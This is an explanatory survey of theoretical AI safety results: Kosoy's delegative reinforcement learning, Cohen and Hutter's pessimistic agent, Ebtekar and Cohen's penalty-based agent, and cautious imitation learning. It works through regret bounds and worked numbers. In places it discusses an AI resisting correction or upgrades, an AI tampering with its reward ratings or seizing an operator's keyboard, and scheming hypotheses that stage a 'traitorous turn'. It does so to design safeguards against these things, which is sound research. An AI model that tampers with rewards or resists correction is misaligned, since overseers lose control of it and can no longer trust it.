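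Kosoy also used the new principle to clarify what corrigibility could mean. Designers want to be able to correct an AI because they may have made mistakes about its goals, but they may equally have made mistakes about its willingness to accept correction. In her view, corrigibility only makes sense if we assume that some part of the design is free of error. For the Hippocratic principle, this part is the AI's access to reliable, though possibly incomplete, information about the user's behaviour and preferences. Given that, the AI may resist an upgrade only if it can conclude with high confidence that resisting is harmless. A favourable expectation is not enough, because the positive part in the formula prevents gains in some worlds from offsetting losses in others.

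The protocol requires less of the user than Kosoy's earlier models do. The user may sometimes do things that lead to disaster, and the AI only has to avoid doing them much more often than the user does. In delegative reinforcement learning, for which Kosoy had already proved a regret bound, the user must never enter a trap and must at least sometimes take the best action.

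## Letting one regret bound cover safety too: delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's earlier regret bound suggests that a separate safety criterion may be unnecessary. Suppose we measure regret from the first step of a run in worlds that contain traps. A trap removes a fixed share of all future reward, so an agent with near-zero regret must have a low probability of entering a trap that removes a large share. A single bound would then cover both competence and safety. The two-world example shows that no agent can achieve such a bound unaided, but an agent that can ask for help may be able to.

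In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent can either act or query the mentor at each step. If it queries, the mentor chooses an action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees both the action and the new state. J. Clouse studied this arrangement in 1997 under the name "ask for help", but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work, announced in *New paper* (2019) that she would present her result at a workshop on safe machine learning that spring.

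She reached it in stages. In her earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the mentor knows both the environment and the rewards, and the agent knows neither. The regret bound there assumes that the mentor's most likely action is always optimal. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) let the agent see the rewards and required much less of the mentor, but the bound was weaker. Total regret over n steps could grow as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3), or about 32,000 instead of 10,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants.

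### What the mentor has to be like

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if, in every state, each action the mentor takes with positive probability is safe and the mentor takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε. Safety in Kosoy's sense rules out entering traps, and "optimal" means optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1.

A mentor can meet both conditions and still be poor at the task. Suppose there are four actions, none of them dangerous, and one gives a reward of 1 per step while the others give 0. A mentor who picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below ¼, but averages a reward of 0.25 per step. An agent that always queried this mentor would have a normalised regret of 0.75 however long it ran. The agent therefore has to outperform its mentor without trying anything the mentor would never do.

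### How the agent decides when to ask

Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes both a possible world and how the mentor would behave in it. The agent starts by giving them all equal probability. It then uses posterior sampling, a method in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy adds a test that settles when to query:

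1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent samples a hypothesis.
2. At each step it works out an optimal action under that hypothesis, choosing one that the mentor would take with a probability above ε if the hypothesis were true.
3. If the mentor might take this action under every surviving hypothesis, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the agent queries the mentor instead.
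4. The agent updates its probabilities on the new state and, after a query, on what the mentor did.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the sampled hypothesis is among them, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and queries if there is none.

In the two-world example, let hypothesis 1 be that a is safe and the mentor always plays a, and let hypothesis 2 be that b is safe and the mentor always plays b. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true but the agent samples hypothesis 2 and so plans to play b. The mentor would never play b under hypothesis 1, so the agent asks the mentor. The mentor plays a, which is impossible under hypothesis 2. The agent then discards hypothesis 2 and plays a from then on, with zero regret after a single query.

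The agent can act in a state without first seeing the mentor act there. Kosoy made this point in the comments on Michael Cohen's essay *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, when a reader suggested that all the safety came from copying actions the human had already taken. The agent generalises through its hypotheses. For example, if a delivery robot's surviving hypotheses all imply that its mentor would drive across any dry floor, the robot can cross a dry floor in a building that neither of them has visited. The regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses. If the agent had to see every state first, the bound would grow with the number of states instead.

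The agent acts without asking the mentor only if the mentor might take the same action under every surviving hypothesis. While the true hypothesis survives, the real mentor might therefore take any action the agent takes without asking, and a sane mentor never takes an unsafe one. So the agent can enter a trap only after discarding the true hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the probability of this, averaged over the N possible worlds, is at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, it is at most 0.9 per cent on average, and so at most 9 per cent in any one world.

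This part of the argument uses only the mentor's avoidance of traps. Competence requires the mentor to act optimally now and then, since otherwise the agent might never be able to try the best action. So although DRL has a single theorem, its proof handles the two demands largely separately.

The number of queries is limited because each one is informative. When the agent asks about an action under the sampled hypothesis, that hypothesis has a probability of at least η and gives the mentor more than an ε chance of taking the action. Another hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, gives the mentor no chance of taking it. What the mentor does is therefore evidence about which is right. Kosoy proves that the expected information from a query is at least

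η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which is roughly proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, and it cannot learn more than that in total. Dividing ln N by the information per query gives a limit on the expected number of queries over the whole run. For N = 10, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this comes to about 61,000 on average over the ten worlds, no matter how long the run lasts.

Strictly, this limit holds for an imaginary agent that receives a signal revealing the true hypothesis whenever the real agent would have discarded it. The proof first covers the imaginary agent, then accounts for the small probability that the real one behaves differently.

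### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Kosoy's paper bounds the agent's regret averaged over the N hypotheses. If the mentor is ε-sane under each of them and γ is close enough to 1, then

average regret ≤ C · [ ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) ].

Here A is the number of actions, and C is an unspecified constant. The parameter τ measures how much reward the agent can lose through an ordinary, recoverable mistake. Formally, it is the largest rate at which the optimal value of any state changes as the discount factor rises from γ towards 1, averaged over the hypotheses. A value of 9 means, roughly, that the agent loses no more than nine steps of maximal reward when recovering from a mistake.

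Each term covers a different way of losing reward. The term ηN covers the possibility that the agent discards the true hypothesis, after which it may lose everything. The term τ/T covers the recoverable losses from ending an interval in a worse state than an optimal policy would have reached. The square root comes from following a wrong hypothesis's policy until the agent can tell from the rewards that the hypothesis is wrong. The last term is the reward lost by querying, since the mentor's actions may be far from optimal.

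The designers choose η and T, and they cannot make every term small at once. A lower η makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but the agent then takes longer to eliminate wrong hypotheses and asks more questions. Longer intervals mean fewer switches of policy, but more time spent on a wrong policy once the agent has sampled one. Corollary 1 balances these effects by letting η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). In every one of the N worlds, the regret then satisfies

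Reg < C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(τ + 1)]^(1/4).

The number of queries D satisfies, for every K,

Pr[D > K] ≤ C · [ Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) · (N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + A)³ / (1 − γ))^(1/4) ].

The bound on regret thus falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of queries allowed grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the agent's horizon in steps, a horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the bound on regret tenfold and permits about ten times as many queries, so queries become a smaller fraction of all actions as the horizon grows. But the algorithm has to be set up for a particular γ in advance, and Kosoy's result does not cover an agent that runs past the horizon its designers intended.

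### How long the run must be before the bound means anything

Kosoy gives no numerical example, and putting numbers into her formula shows how loose the bound is. Take 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1, 4 actions and a cost parameter of 9, and set the unspecified constant C in Corollary 1 to 1. Then

Ξ = (10⁶ × 2.303 × 14 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 134.

For a regret bound of 0.1, (1 − γ)^(1/4) must be about 0.00075, so 1 − γ must be about 3 in 10 trillion. The table gives the figures for other bounds.

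| Bound on regret | Required 1 − γ | Horizon in steps | Time at one action per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 320 million | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.2 billion | 160 years |
| 0.1 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.2 trillion | 100,000 years |
| 0.01 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 32,000 trillion | 1 billion years |

Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for horizons shorter than 320 million steps. At a horizon of 3.2 trillion steps, the corollary sets η at 0.001 and T at 1,000. It also guarantees that, with at least 80 per cent probability, the agent makes no more than about 5.7 million queries. This is fewer than two per million steps, but still a great many for one human mentor.

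Much of the looseness comes from demanding a guarantee for each world separately. Theorem 1 bounds an average, and the only way to turn that into a worst-case bound is to multiply by N. A horizon of about 320 million steps is enough to guarantee an average regret of 0.1 over the ten worlds, but that average still allows the agent to lose everything in one of them. The required horizon also grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 instead of ten, it is 3 trillion times longer for the same bound in every world.

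These figures depend on the constant in Theorem 1. If we set it to 1 and keep the same η and T, the bound for each world is 0.3 instead of 0.1, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes a horizon about 80 times as long. The true constant could be larger or smaller. The algorithm may also do far better than the bound Kosoy proved. In the two-world example, it needs one query and has no regret. The theorem shows that a long enough run makes regret small, which was not obvious in worlds with traps, but we cannot use it to certify any system that people might build.

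### Whether such a mentor exists

It is hard to believe that a human mentor would never do anything irreversible in any state, and Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for humans. She adds that it makes the theory unsuitable for her ultimate goal of using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid all of them.

The requirement is also brittle. The test in step 3 checks only whether the mentor *might* take an action, not how often. Suppose a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing a fatal button by accident, and every surviving hypothesis reflects this. The button then passes the test. If the agent samples a wrong hypothesis under which pressing the button is optimal, it will press it without asking. The agent's risk of pressing the button can therefore be large even though the mentor's is tiny.

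In the discussion of Cohen's essay, Kosoy proposed several ways to weaken the assumptions. Instead of occasionally acting optimally, the mentor could occasionally take actions that are good enough, if we then measure the agent against the best policy made up of such actions. To guard against rare blunders, we would limit how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the mentor's, as in quantilization. If the mentor loses long-run value only very slowly, any policy close enough to the mentor's also loses it slowly. Kosoy had already worked out an extension for catastrophes that are under way before the agent acts, which allows the mentor a small chance of causing irreparable harm.

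She also suggests requiring the mentor to be sane only according to the mentor's own beliefs, which is an easier condition for a human to meet. The agent would then do nearly as well as possible according to those beliefs, and the mentor would see building it as the best available strategy, even if the mentor was wrong about the world. But if the mentor believes that a fatal action is harmless, the agent may believe it too, and the guarantee gives no protection.

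A mentor who acts sensibly alone may not do so when taking over somebody else's plan partway through. One critic gave the example of an AI that is building a nuclear reactor and hands control to a mentor who does not understand reactors. Kosoy proposes that the mentor keep a diary, writing down the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it. A sane mentor would not start building a reactor without an explanation of how reactors work. The agent may only do what the mentor might do, so it would also have to write an explanation first, and the explanation would have to be one the mentor could have written. The critic thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the rules of DRL rather than from a separate technique.

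The diary limits manipulation, since the agent can only use arguments that the mentor might have come up with. Kosoy concedes that this is not enough, because an agent could write down every argument for a plan and leave out every argument against it. She hoped to fix this with debate, but that brings back the problem that nobody can check a plan against all possible rebuttals.

Another critic asked whether DRL is any safer than having people review every action the AI takes. Kosoy replied that the current version is more or less a way to reduce the work of such a review, provided that the reviewer is conservative and rejects whatever they do not understand. Even this is useful, because nobody could review trillions of actions individually.

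### Deliberate harm as a form of ignorance

DRL protects an agent from traps it does not know about. The same critic doubted that this was the right problem. He thought an advanced AI was unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and he was far more worried about an AI that worked against people on purpose.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate harm can be seen as ignorance from a suitable point of view. Her main exception was the non-Cartesian daemon, which acts through channels that the theory leaves out. She gave two examples, one involving the agent's rewards and the other its beliefs.

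A corrupt state is one in which the rewards no longer match what the designers intended, and in which the mentor may have become unreliable too. An AI that tampers with its own ratings has entered a corrupt state. The tampering looks deliberate, but we can also describe the AI as not knowing that the high ratings have become meaningless. It can't learn this from the rewards or the mentor.

In 2017, Kosoy extended the theory to cover this. The agent starts in an uncorrupted state. The mentor must never leave the uncorrupted states and has to be sane only in them. Each uncorrupted state must have at least one very nearly optimal action that is certain not to lead to corruption. Any two hypotheses must agree about the reward in any situation that is uncorrupted under both. Under these conditions, regret still falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4).

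The algorithm needs only a small change. In each hypothesis, the designers replace all corrupt states with a single inescapable state with zero reward, so the algorithm treats corruption like any other trap. Suppose the agent samples a hypothesis under which perfect ratings are genuine however it obtains them. It may then plan to tamper with the rating system. But under another hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out, tampering is corrupt and the mentor would never do it, so the agent asks the mentor and learns from what the mentor does.

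This protection depends on a hypothesis that correctly describes the corruption. The critic suspected that finding one was the main difficulty, and that there would be many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy did not think the prior would be harder to construct than the one any advanced AI needs, because an AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already model people in detail. Modelling the mentor as well should not make the task much harder, though it does weaken the regret bound. She also conceded that treating states as either corrupt or not is a great simplification, since real corruption comes in degrees and real mentors avoid only most of it.

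Her second example is the hostile hypothesis. A rich enough prior may contain hypotheses that are models of scheming agents. Such a hypothesis can predict everything correctly for years, so the AI comes to trust it. Then, at what Kosoy calls the traitorous turn, it produces a false prediction that leads the AI to do something irreversible. The agent inside the hypothesis intends the harm, but the AI has only made a mistake about the world.

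In DRL the mistake need not be fatal, because the true hypothesis has fit the past equally well and the agent may not have discarded it. Suppose that, under the hostile hypothesis, a fatal action is optimal and the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of taking it, while under the true hypothesis the mentor never takes it. The agent then has to query the mentor. If the two hypotheses otherwise agree about the mentor, each query in which the mentor does something else multiplies the odds in favour of the hostile hypothesis by 0.9. Starting from even odds and with η = 0.001, the agent discards the hostile hypothesis after 66 such queries and never takes the fatal action on its own.

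This is a strength because the agent only needs to notice that its hypotheses disagree about the mentor, without recognising the hypothesis as hostile. But the true hypothesis must still have a probability of at least η when the turn comes. If hostile hypotheses begin with more than 99.9 per cent of the prior, or predict ordinary events better than the supposedly true one does, the agent may already have discarded the only hypothesis that would have made it ask the mentor.

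### Cohen's argument that safety is only asymptotic

Cohen doubted that anyone could prove a learning agent safe for its whole lifetime. He had recently shown that, under certain assumptions, a particular agent eventually becomes harmless with probability 1, and in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* he asked whether designers could aim for a stronger guarantee.

Cohen supposes that somebody has built an agent that correctly understands what counts as evidence about human values. Since the agent can learn almost any values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a positive probability that they will flip exactly the bits needed to produce that sequence. So the probability that the agent stays safe for its entire lifetime is less than 1. The argument does not rule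 out safety in the long run, because the frequency of flipped bits settles to a tiny value that a competent learner should be able to allow for. Cohen was happy to accept the risk from cosmic rays themselves, but he was concerned with what kind of theorem researchers should try to prove.

Kosoy answered that DRL is safe "not just asymptotically". Her bound applies to a definite γ and covers the run from its first step, when the agent knows least. Another participant suggested a similar guarantee that the agent will be within a small distance of optimal by a given time with a given probability. He thought this was probably achievable in MDPs but not in general environments.

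Cohen's argument and Kosoy's theorem are consistent, because the argument rules out safety with probability 1 and the theorem leaves a small probability of disaster. In practice, a small, known probability of disaster over the whole run is more useful than certainty in the limit, since an agent that is certain to become safe eventually may do its damage first. However, although Kosoy's bound is not asymptotic in form, it gives little information until the horizon is extremely long. With the figures above, it gives none about the first ten years of an agent that acts once a second.

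Cohen also commented on Kosoy's 2017 essay. He noted that one of her proofs discards all states that the agent cannot reach from its starting state, and concluded that her result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which no mistake is permanent. This appears to be a misunderstanding. In the two-world example, the agent can reach the trap from its starting state but cannot get back. The proof would keep both states, so the environment would still be non-ergodic.

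### The limit of a finite list

The theorem assumes that one of a finite number N of hypotheses correctly describes both the true world and the mentor. The worlds must be MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Kosoy had earlier covered a countably infinite set of hypotheses, but showed only that regret goes to zero in each world, without a rate that holds for all of them. Other researchers have since proved results for infinite state spaces under different assumptions.

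Kosoy expected that better bounds could depend on the complexity of the set of hypotheses instead of its size. She also said it doesn't matter whether an AI has an explicit list of hypotheses. She uses an algorithm's "prior" to mean roughly whichever probability distribution gives the best regret bound for that algorithm. A participant in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that deep reinforcement learning must satisfy bounds of this kind too, while admitting that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate. Until somebody does, designers can't use the claim to predict when such a system will ask for help.

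If the truth is missing from the list, the agent may observe something that is impossible under every surviving hypothesis. Updating its probabilities then requires dividing by zero, and Kosoy's algorithm may do anything from that point. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the list initially contains the truth. Under that assumption, the failure can happen only if the agent has discarded the truth.

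The agent may also get no warning. For example, a truck might consider only hypotheses in which a certain bridge is sound and the mentor drives across it. The bridge actually has a weakness, and the real mentor would have noticed it and stopped. Because the mentor might cross under every hypothesis, the truck crosses without asking.

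## Bounding the chance that the agent does something unprecedented

The truck in the bridge example would have been more careful if, for each world in which the bridge holds, it had also considered one that is identical up to that moment but where the bridge collapses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that does this.

If designers could define the set of all bad outcomes, they could program an agent to avoid them, but a complex environment will contain failures that no one has thought of. Designers do know that such failures have not happened yet. Cohen and Hutter therefore look for a guarantee that covers any sufficiently simple event without a precedent in the agent's history, so that designers need not specify the harms in advance.

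In a small MDP, a weak agent could simply watch a mentor and copy only the actions the mentor has taken in the current state. But in a complex world an agent rarely sees the same state twice, and if the world changes over time, an action that was safe last week may not be safe today. Cohen and Hutter drop the MDP assumption and let the environment depend on the whole history. They assume only that the true environment μ belongs to a countable set of world-models to which the agent gives positive prior weight. This is realizability again, but it is much milder than Kosoy's assumption of a finite list, because the set can contain every computable environment.

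### How the pessimistic agent chooses

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by their current probability. It keeps the most probable ones, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief. It then follows the policy whose expected discounted reward is highest in the worst of these worlds:

π^β = argmax over π of min over kept ν of V_ν^π(h),

where V_ν^π(h) is the value of policy π in world ν after history h.

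Suppose an agent has five world-models with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. In the three most probable models, an untested plan has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, while a familiar routine has values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. An ordinary Bayesian agent chooses the plan because its average value is higher, whatever the last two models predict. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps the top three models and chooses the routine, because its worst case is 0.5 and the plan's is 0.1. With β = 0.75, it keeps only the top two and chooses the plan, because the plan's worst case is now 0.8 and the routine's is 0.6.

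Such an agent would rarely explore, so it also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, drawn afresh at each step. If the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 10 per cent. It always defers if its worst-case value is zero, which means that every available policy might earn nothing. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so a reward of zero occurs only in the agent's models, where it can represent disaster.

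They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and the probability of a query goes to zero. Both results are asymptotic, without convergence rates. The first, like asymptotic optimality, does not count past mistakes against the agent.

### The theorem on respecting precedent

An event E is a set of histories, each ending in an action, and E happens when the agent's history is in the set. "The latest action opens the reactor door" is an event. "The latest action will probably cause a blackout next year" is also an event if some program can decide from the history whether it is true. The theorem can therefore cover a catastrophe that nobody recognises at the time.

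Cohen and Hutter call their main safety result, Theorem 11, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the following holds throughout the agent's lifetime: if E has never happened, the agent does not make it happen. Either E never happens, or it first happens through an action that the mentor chose.

Here β is the share of belief that the agent's kept models must cover, and w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ) measures how simple E is, where μ_E is a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero from the moment E happens. The agent's set of models must include every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to check for E within related limits. Without these conditions, μ_E might not be among the models.

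The proof relies on μ_E and μ making the same predictions until E happens. Before then, the probability of μ_E stays at c_E times that of μ, whatever the agent observes. If the probability of μ_E is greater than 1 − β, the agent must be keeping μ_E, because the models it leaves out have a combined probability below 1 − β. In μ_E, any action that causes E leads to zero reward forever, so its worst-case value is zero. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it; otherwise, it defers to the mentor.

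The agent can therefore cause E only if the probability it assigns to the true environment falls so low that μ_E drops out too. That probability can fall through bad luck, when a wrong model predicts a run of observations better. But in the true environment the inverse of this probability is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. So the probability has at most a 1 in k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its starting value. For μ_E to drop out, the probability must fall from w(μ) to (1 − β)/c_E, which gives the failure bound.

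The theorem concerns one event at a time, but the argument also covers many events together. The bad luck that would make the agent drop μ_E depends on E only through c_E, so the same bound limits the total chance that the agent is the first to cause *any* event whose constant is at least c_E. Designers therefore don't have to add up separate risks for millions of possible catastrophes.

It follows that if a program within the limits can identify the actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one of them goes to zero as β approaches 1. The agent also has no reason to cause E as a means to something else as long as μ_E remains among the kept models, because in the worst case any plan is worthless from the moment it causes E.

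### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose that c_E = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and w(μ) = 0.01. For a failure chance of 1 per cent,

1 − β = 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻¹⁰,

so the agent has to take account of world-models to which it gives a probability of only about one in 10 billion. Designers can ease this by letting the mentor choose all the actions at first. If that raises the weight of the true environment to one half, 1 − β can be about one in 200 million.

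The description of E matters far more. If the prior halves the weight of a model for each extra bit in its program, c_E = 2⁻²⁰ means that E can be specified in 20 extra bits, less than three letters of text take up. If E took a hundred bytes to specify, which is still very short for a computer program, c_E would be 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ and 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻²⁴⁵. The program for μ_E can reuse parts of the program for μ, so an event described in terms that the world-model already contains may take few extra bits to specify, but nobody can say how many a real catastrophe would take.

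This makes it harder to claim that the agent will be useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it should outperform a human mentor, because a 99 per cent pessimistic agent can exploit any pattern that its observations make at least 99 per cent likely to be real, and people very often miss such patterns. That seems right for β = 0.99, but with the figures above, this value gives a failure bound of about one million, which guarantees nothing. An agent pessimistic enough for the theorem to apply can rely only on patterns about which it is almost perfectly certain, and a competent human may have missed far fewer of those.

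Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism will discourage tampering with rewards. Suppose the agent's reward is a number that an operator types at a keyboard in Oxford. In one model, the reward is whatever number is entered there, and in another it reflects the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would judge seizing the keyboard by the less favourable one, in which the operator is not satisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as reassuring but informal, and recommend taking the worry about tampering more seriously than the reassurance.

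### A mentor who flips a coin

The agent does not necessarily become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter found a simple counterexample with two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. For every β, the agent's long-run share of heads is greater than one half with probability 1, since otherwise it could not keep matching the mentor's value of ¾ at every point in the run.

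Suppose an observer sees only the sequence of actions and compares two explanations for it, a fair coin and a coin slightly biased towards heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the coin is not fair. E would probably never happen if the mentor chose every action, but with the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1.

Theorem 11 still applies here, because a program can check for E by counting heads. For β close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly does not take the action that completes E, so the mentor must take it. The agent's preference for heads brings the count close to the threshold, the agent then avoids completing E, and at some later query the mentor, who is not counting, flips another head. The theorem therefore limits the chance that the agent takes the last step towards an event, but the agent can still make the event much more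 likely than it would be under the mentor alone. E can be ruled out only if the mentor would not complete it in any situation the agent brings about.

In this example the difference is welcome, since heads is the better choice. But it means that designers cannot use β to set how closely the agent resembles its mentor.

### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler agent that is cautious because of an imagined penalty instead of a worst-case calculation. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and believes it could lose a lot. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to golden handcuffs, the generous pay that keeps an employee from leaving.

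The agent simply maximises expected value under its prior, except when one of two triggers hands control to a mentor:

- **The safety trigger.** If the best value the agent can expect is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
- **The random trigger.** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and follows it for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so that it can learn what the mentors know.

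With L = 999,999, a probability of two in a million that all future rewards will be −L is enough to set off the safety trigger, since the expected value is then at most 1 − 1,000,000 × 0.000002 = −1. The trigger cannot keep going off forever, because the real rewards are never negative and the agent therefore becomes more confident that those in the near future won't be either. Over an unlimited run, the expected number of steps on which the trigger goes off is at most L ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ). For L = 2²⁰, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.01, this bound is about 480 million steps.

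### Measuring novelty by the shortest stopping rule

To say which situations make the agent hand over control, Ebtekar and Cohen use a measure of novelty called stopping complexity, which other researchers had introduced in 2017 and 2018. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts at some point. The stopping complexity K_stop(x) of a history x is the length in bits of the shortest program that halts exactly at the end of x. The related stopping probability,

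M_stop(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

adds up the contributions of all such programs p, where |p| is the length of p.

A moment is novel if a short rule picks it out. "Stop when the temperature first passes 400 degrees" is a short rule, so that moment has low stopping complexity. For an ordinary moment, there may be no rule much shorter than one that gives the step number. More precisely, if an event E happens for the n-th time at the end of x, then the stopping complexity K_stop(x) is at most K(E) + K(n) plus a constant, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n.

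The agent's prior covers all environments that programs can generate, and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs run an ordinary world alongside a stopping program and set every reward to −L once the stopping program halts. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, the agent cannot rule out such a combination, because it fits the past exactly as well as the ordinary world does. At a novel moment, the agent therefore assigns noticeable probability to worlds in which the penalty begins now. Ebtekar and Cohen show that if M_stop of the present history is at least C/(L + 1), for a constant C, the safety trigger goes off and a mentor acts. When the agent does act, it never takes an action that would create a history that novel.

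Their safety corollary follows from this. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is again a constant that doesn't depend on E or L, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. Unlike Theorem 11, this result has no failure probability, and it does not get weaker when the true environment has a small prior weight. In fact the proof uses only the agent's prior and never mentions the true environment, so this half of the theory does not need realizability.

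The corollary also applies after a mentor has caused E once. The agent can cause the n-th occurrence only if n (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L · 2^(−K(E) − C). If L is a million times the minimum, the agent can't cause any of the first 6,000 or so occurrences, so one accident by a mentor doesn't teach it that such accidents are acceptable.

If the mentors are short programs, then "an action that no mentor would take" is also a simple event, and with a large enough L the agent never takes such an action. Humans are not short programs, so for human mentors this version of the guarantee would require an L so large that the guarantee would have little practical meaning. Designers would have to rely on the guarantee for specific simple events instead.

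### What safety costs in the regret theorem

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a regret bound, which the earlier pessimistic agent lacked. Let the shortfall at step t be the amount by which the agent's value is below that of the best mentor, counting only mentors that the random trigger picks with probability ε or more. If the agent does better than all of these mentors, the shortfall is zero. Over the first T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls is at most

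T^(2/3) ln T / (4(1 − γ)) + 12(L + 1)² T^(1/3) / (1 − γ)² + 8L(L + 1)² ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ)³ + 4(L + 2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w(μ)) / ε² + 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3).

The terms cover, in order, the time spent following randomly chosen mentors, the value lost to future interruptions by the random trigger, the value lost to the safety trigger, the agent's errors in predicting how well it and the mentors would do, and the value it misses by following each mentor for only a limited time. Since every term grows more slowly than T, the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3). The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the prior. Like the earlier result, it does not count past mistakes against the agent, so the safety guarantee has to come from the corollary.

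Safety requires a large L, but a larger L loosens the bound on the sum of the shortfalls, because the terms that grow as T^(2/3) contain a factor of L². No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum is at most T, and the theorem is informative only if its bound is below T. Ignoring constants, this requires T > L² T^(2/3), or T > L⁶. The table gives the figures for a single mentor, with w(μ) = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

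| K(E) + C in bits | Smallest L that guarantees safety | Run length at which the regret bound becomes informative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1.7 × 10²² steps |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.9 × 10⁴⁰ steps |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2.2 × 10⁵⁸ steps |

Each extra bit in the description of the event makes the required run 64 times longer. At a billion steps per second, the run in the first row would take more than 500,000 years, and the run in the second would take trillions of times the age of the universe.

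Like Kosoy's bound, these figures reflect only what Ebtekar and Cohen have proved, and the agent may be much faster. A sharper proof might lower the exponent on L.

The schedule of the random trigger directly determines how much the agent relies on its mentors. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps the trigger goes off about once in every hundred steps on which the agent is in charge, and a mentor then takes over for about 230 steps, so mentors choose about 70 per cent of all actions. Their share falls to about 26 per cent after a billion steps and about 4 per cent after a trillion. Designers could choose a schedule that uses the mentors less, but the regret theorem covers only this one.

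### Imitating the mentor cautiously

An agent that only tries to imitate its mentor needs no rewards and no model of the world. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply pessimism to this simpler task. Their imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and queries the mentor with the remaining probability. If one model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another assigns them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and queries with probability 0.2.

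The agent's hypotheses must include the true model of the mentor, but the environment can be anything and never has to restart. Cohen and colleagues prove that queries to the mentor become rare, and that if an event would have been unlikely with the mentor in charge the whole time, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit. In delegative reinforcement learning, a mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing a fatal button could give the agent permission to press it at will. The imitator improves on this because, as long as it keeps the true model, its chance of pressing the button at any step is no higher than the mentor's.

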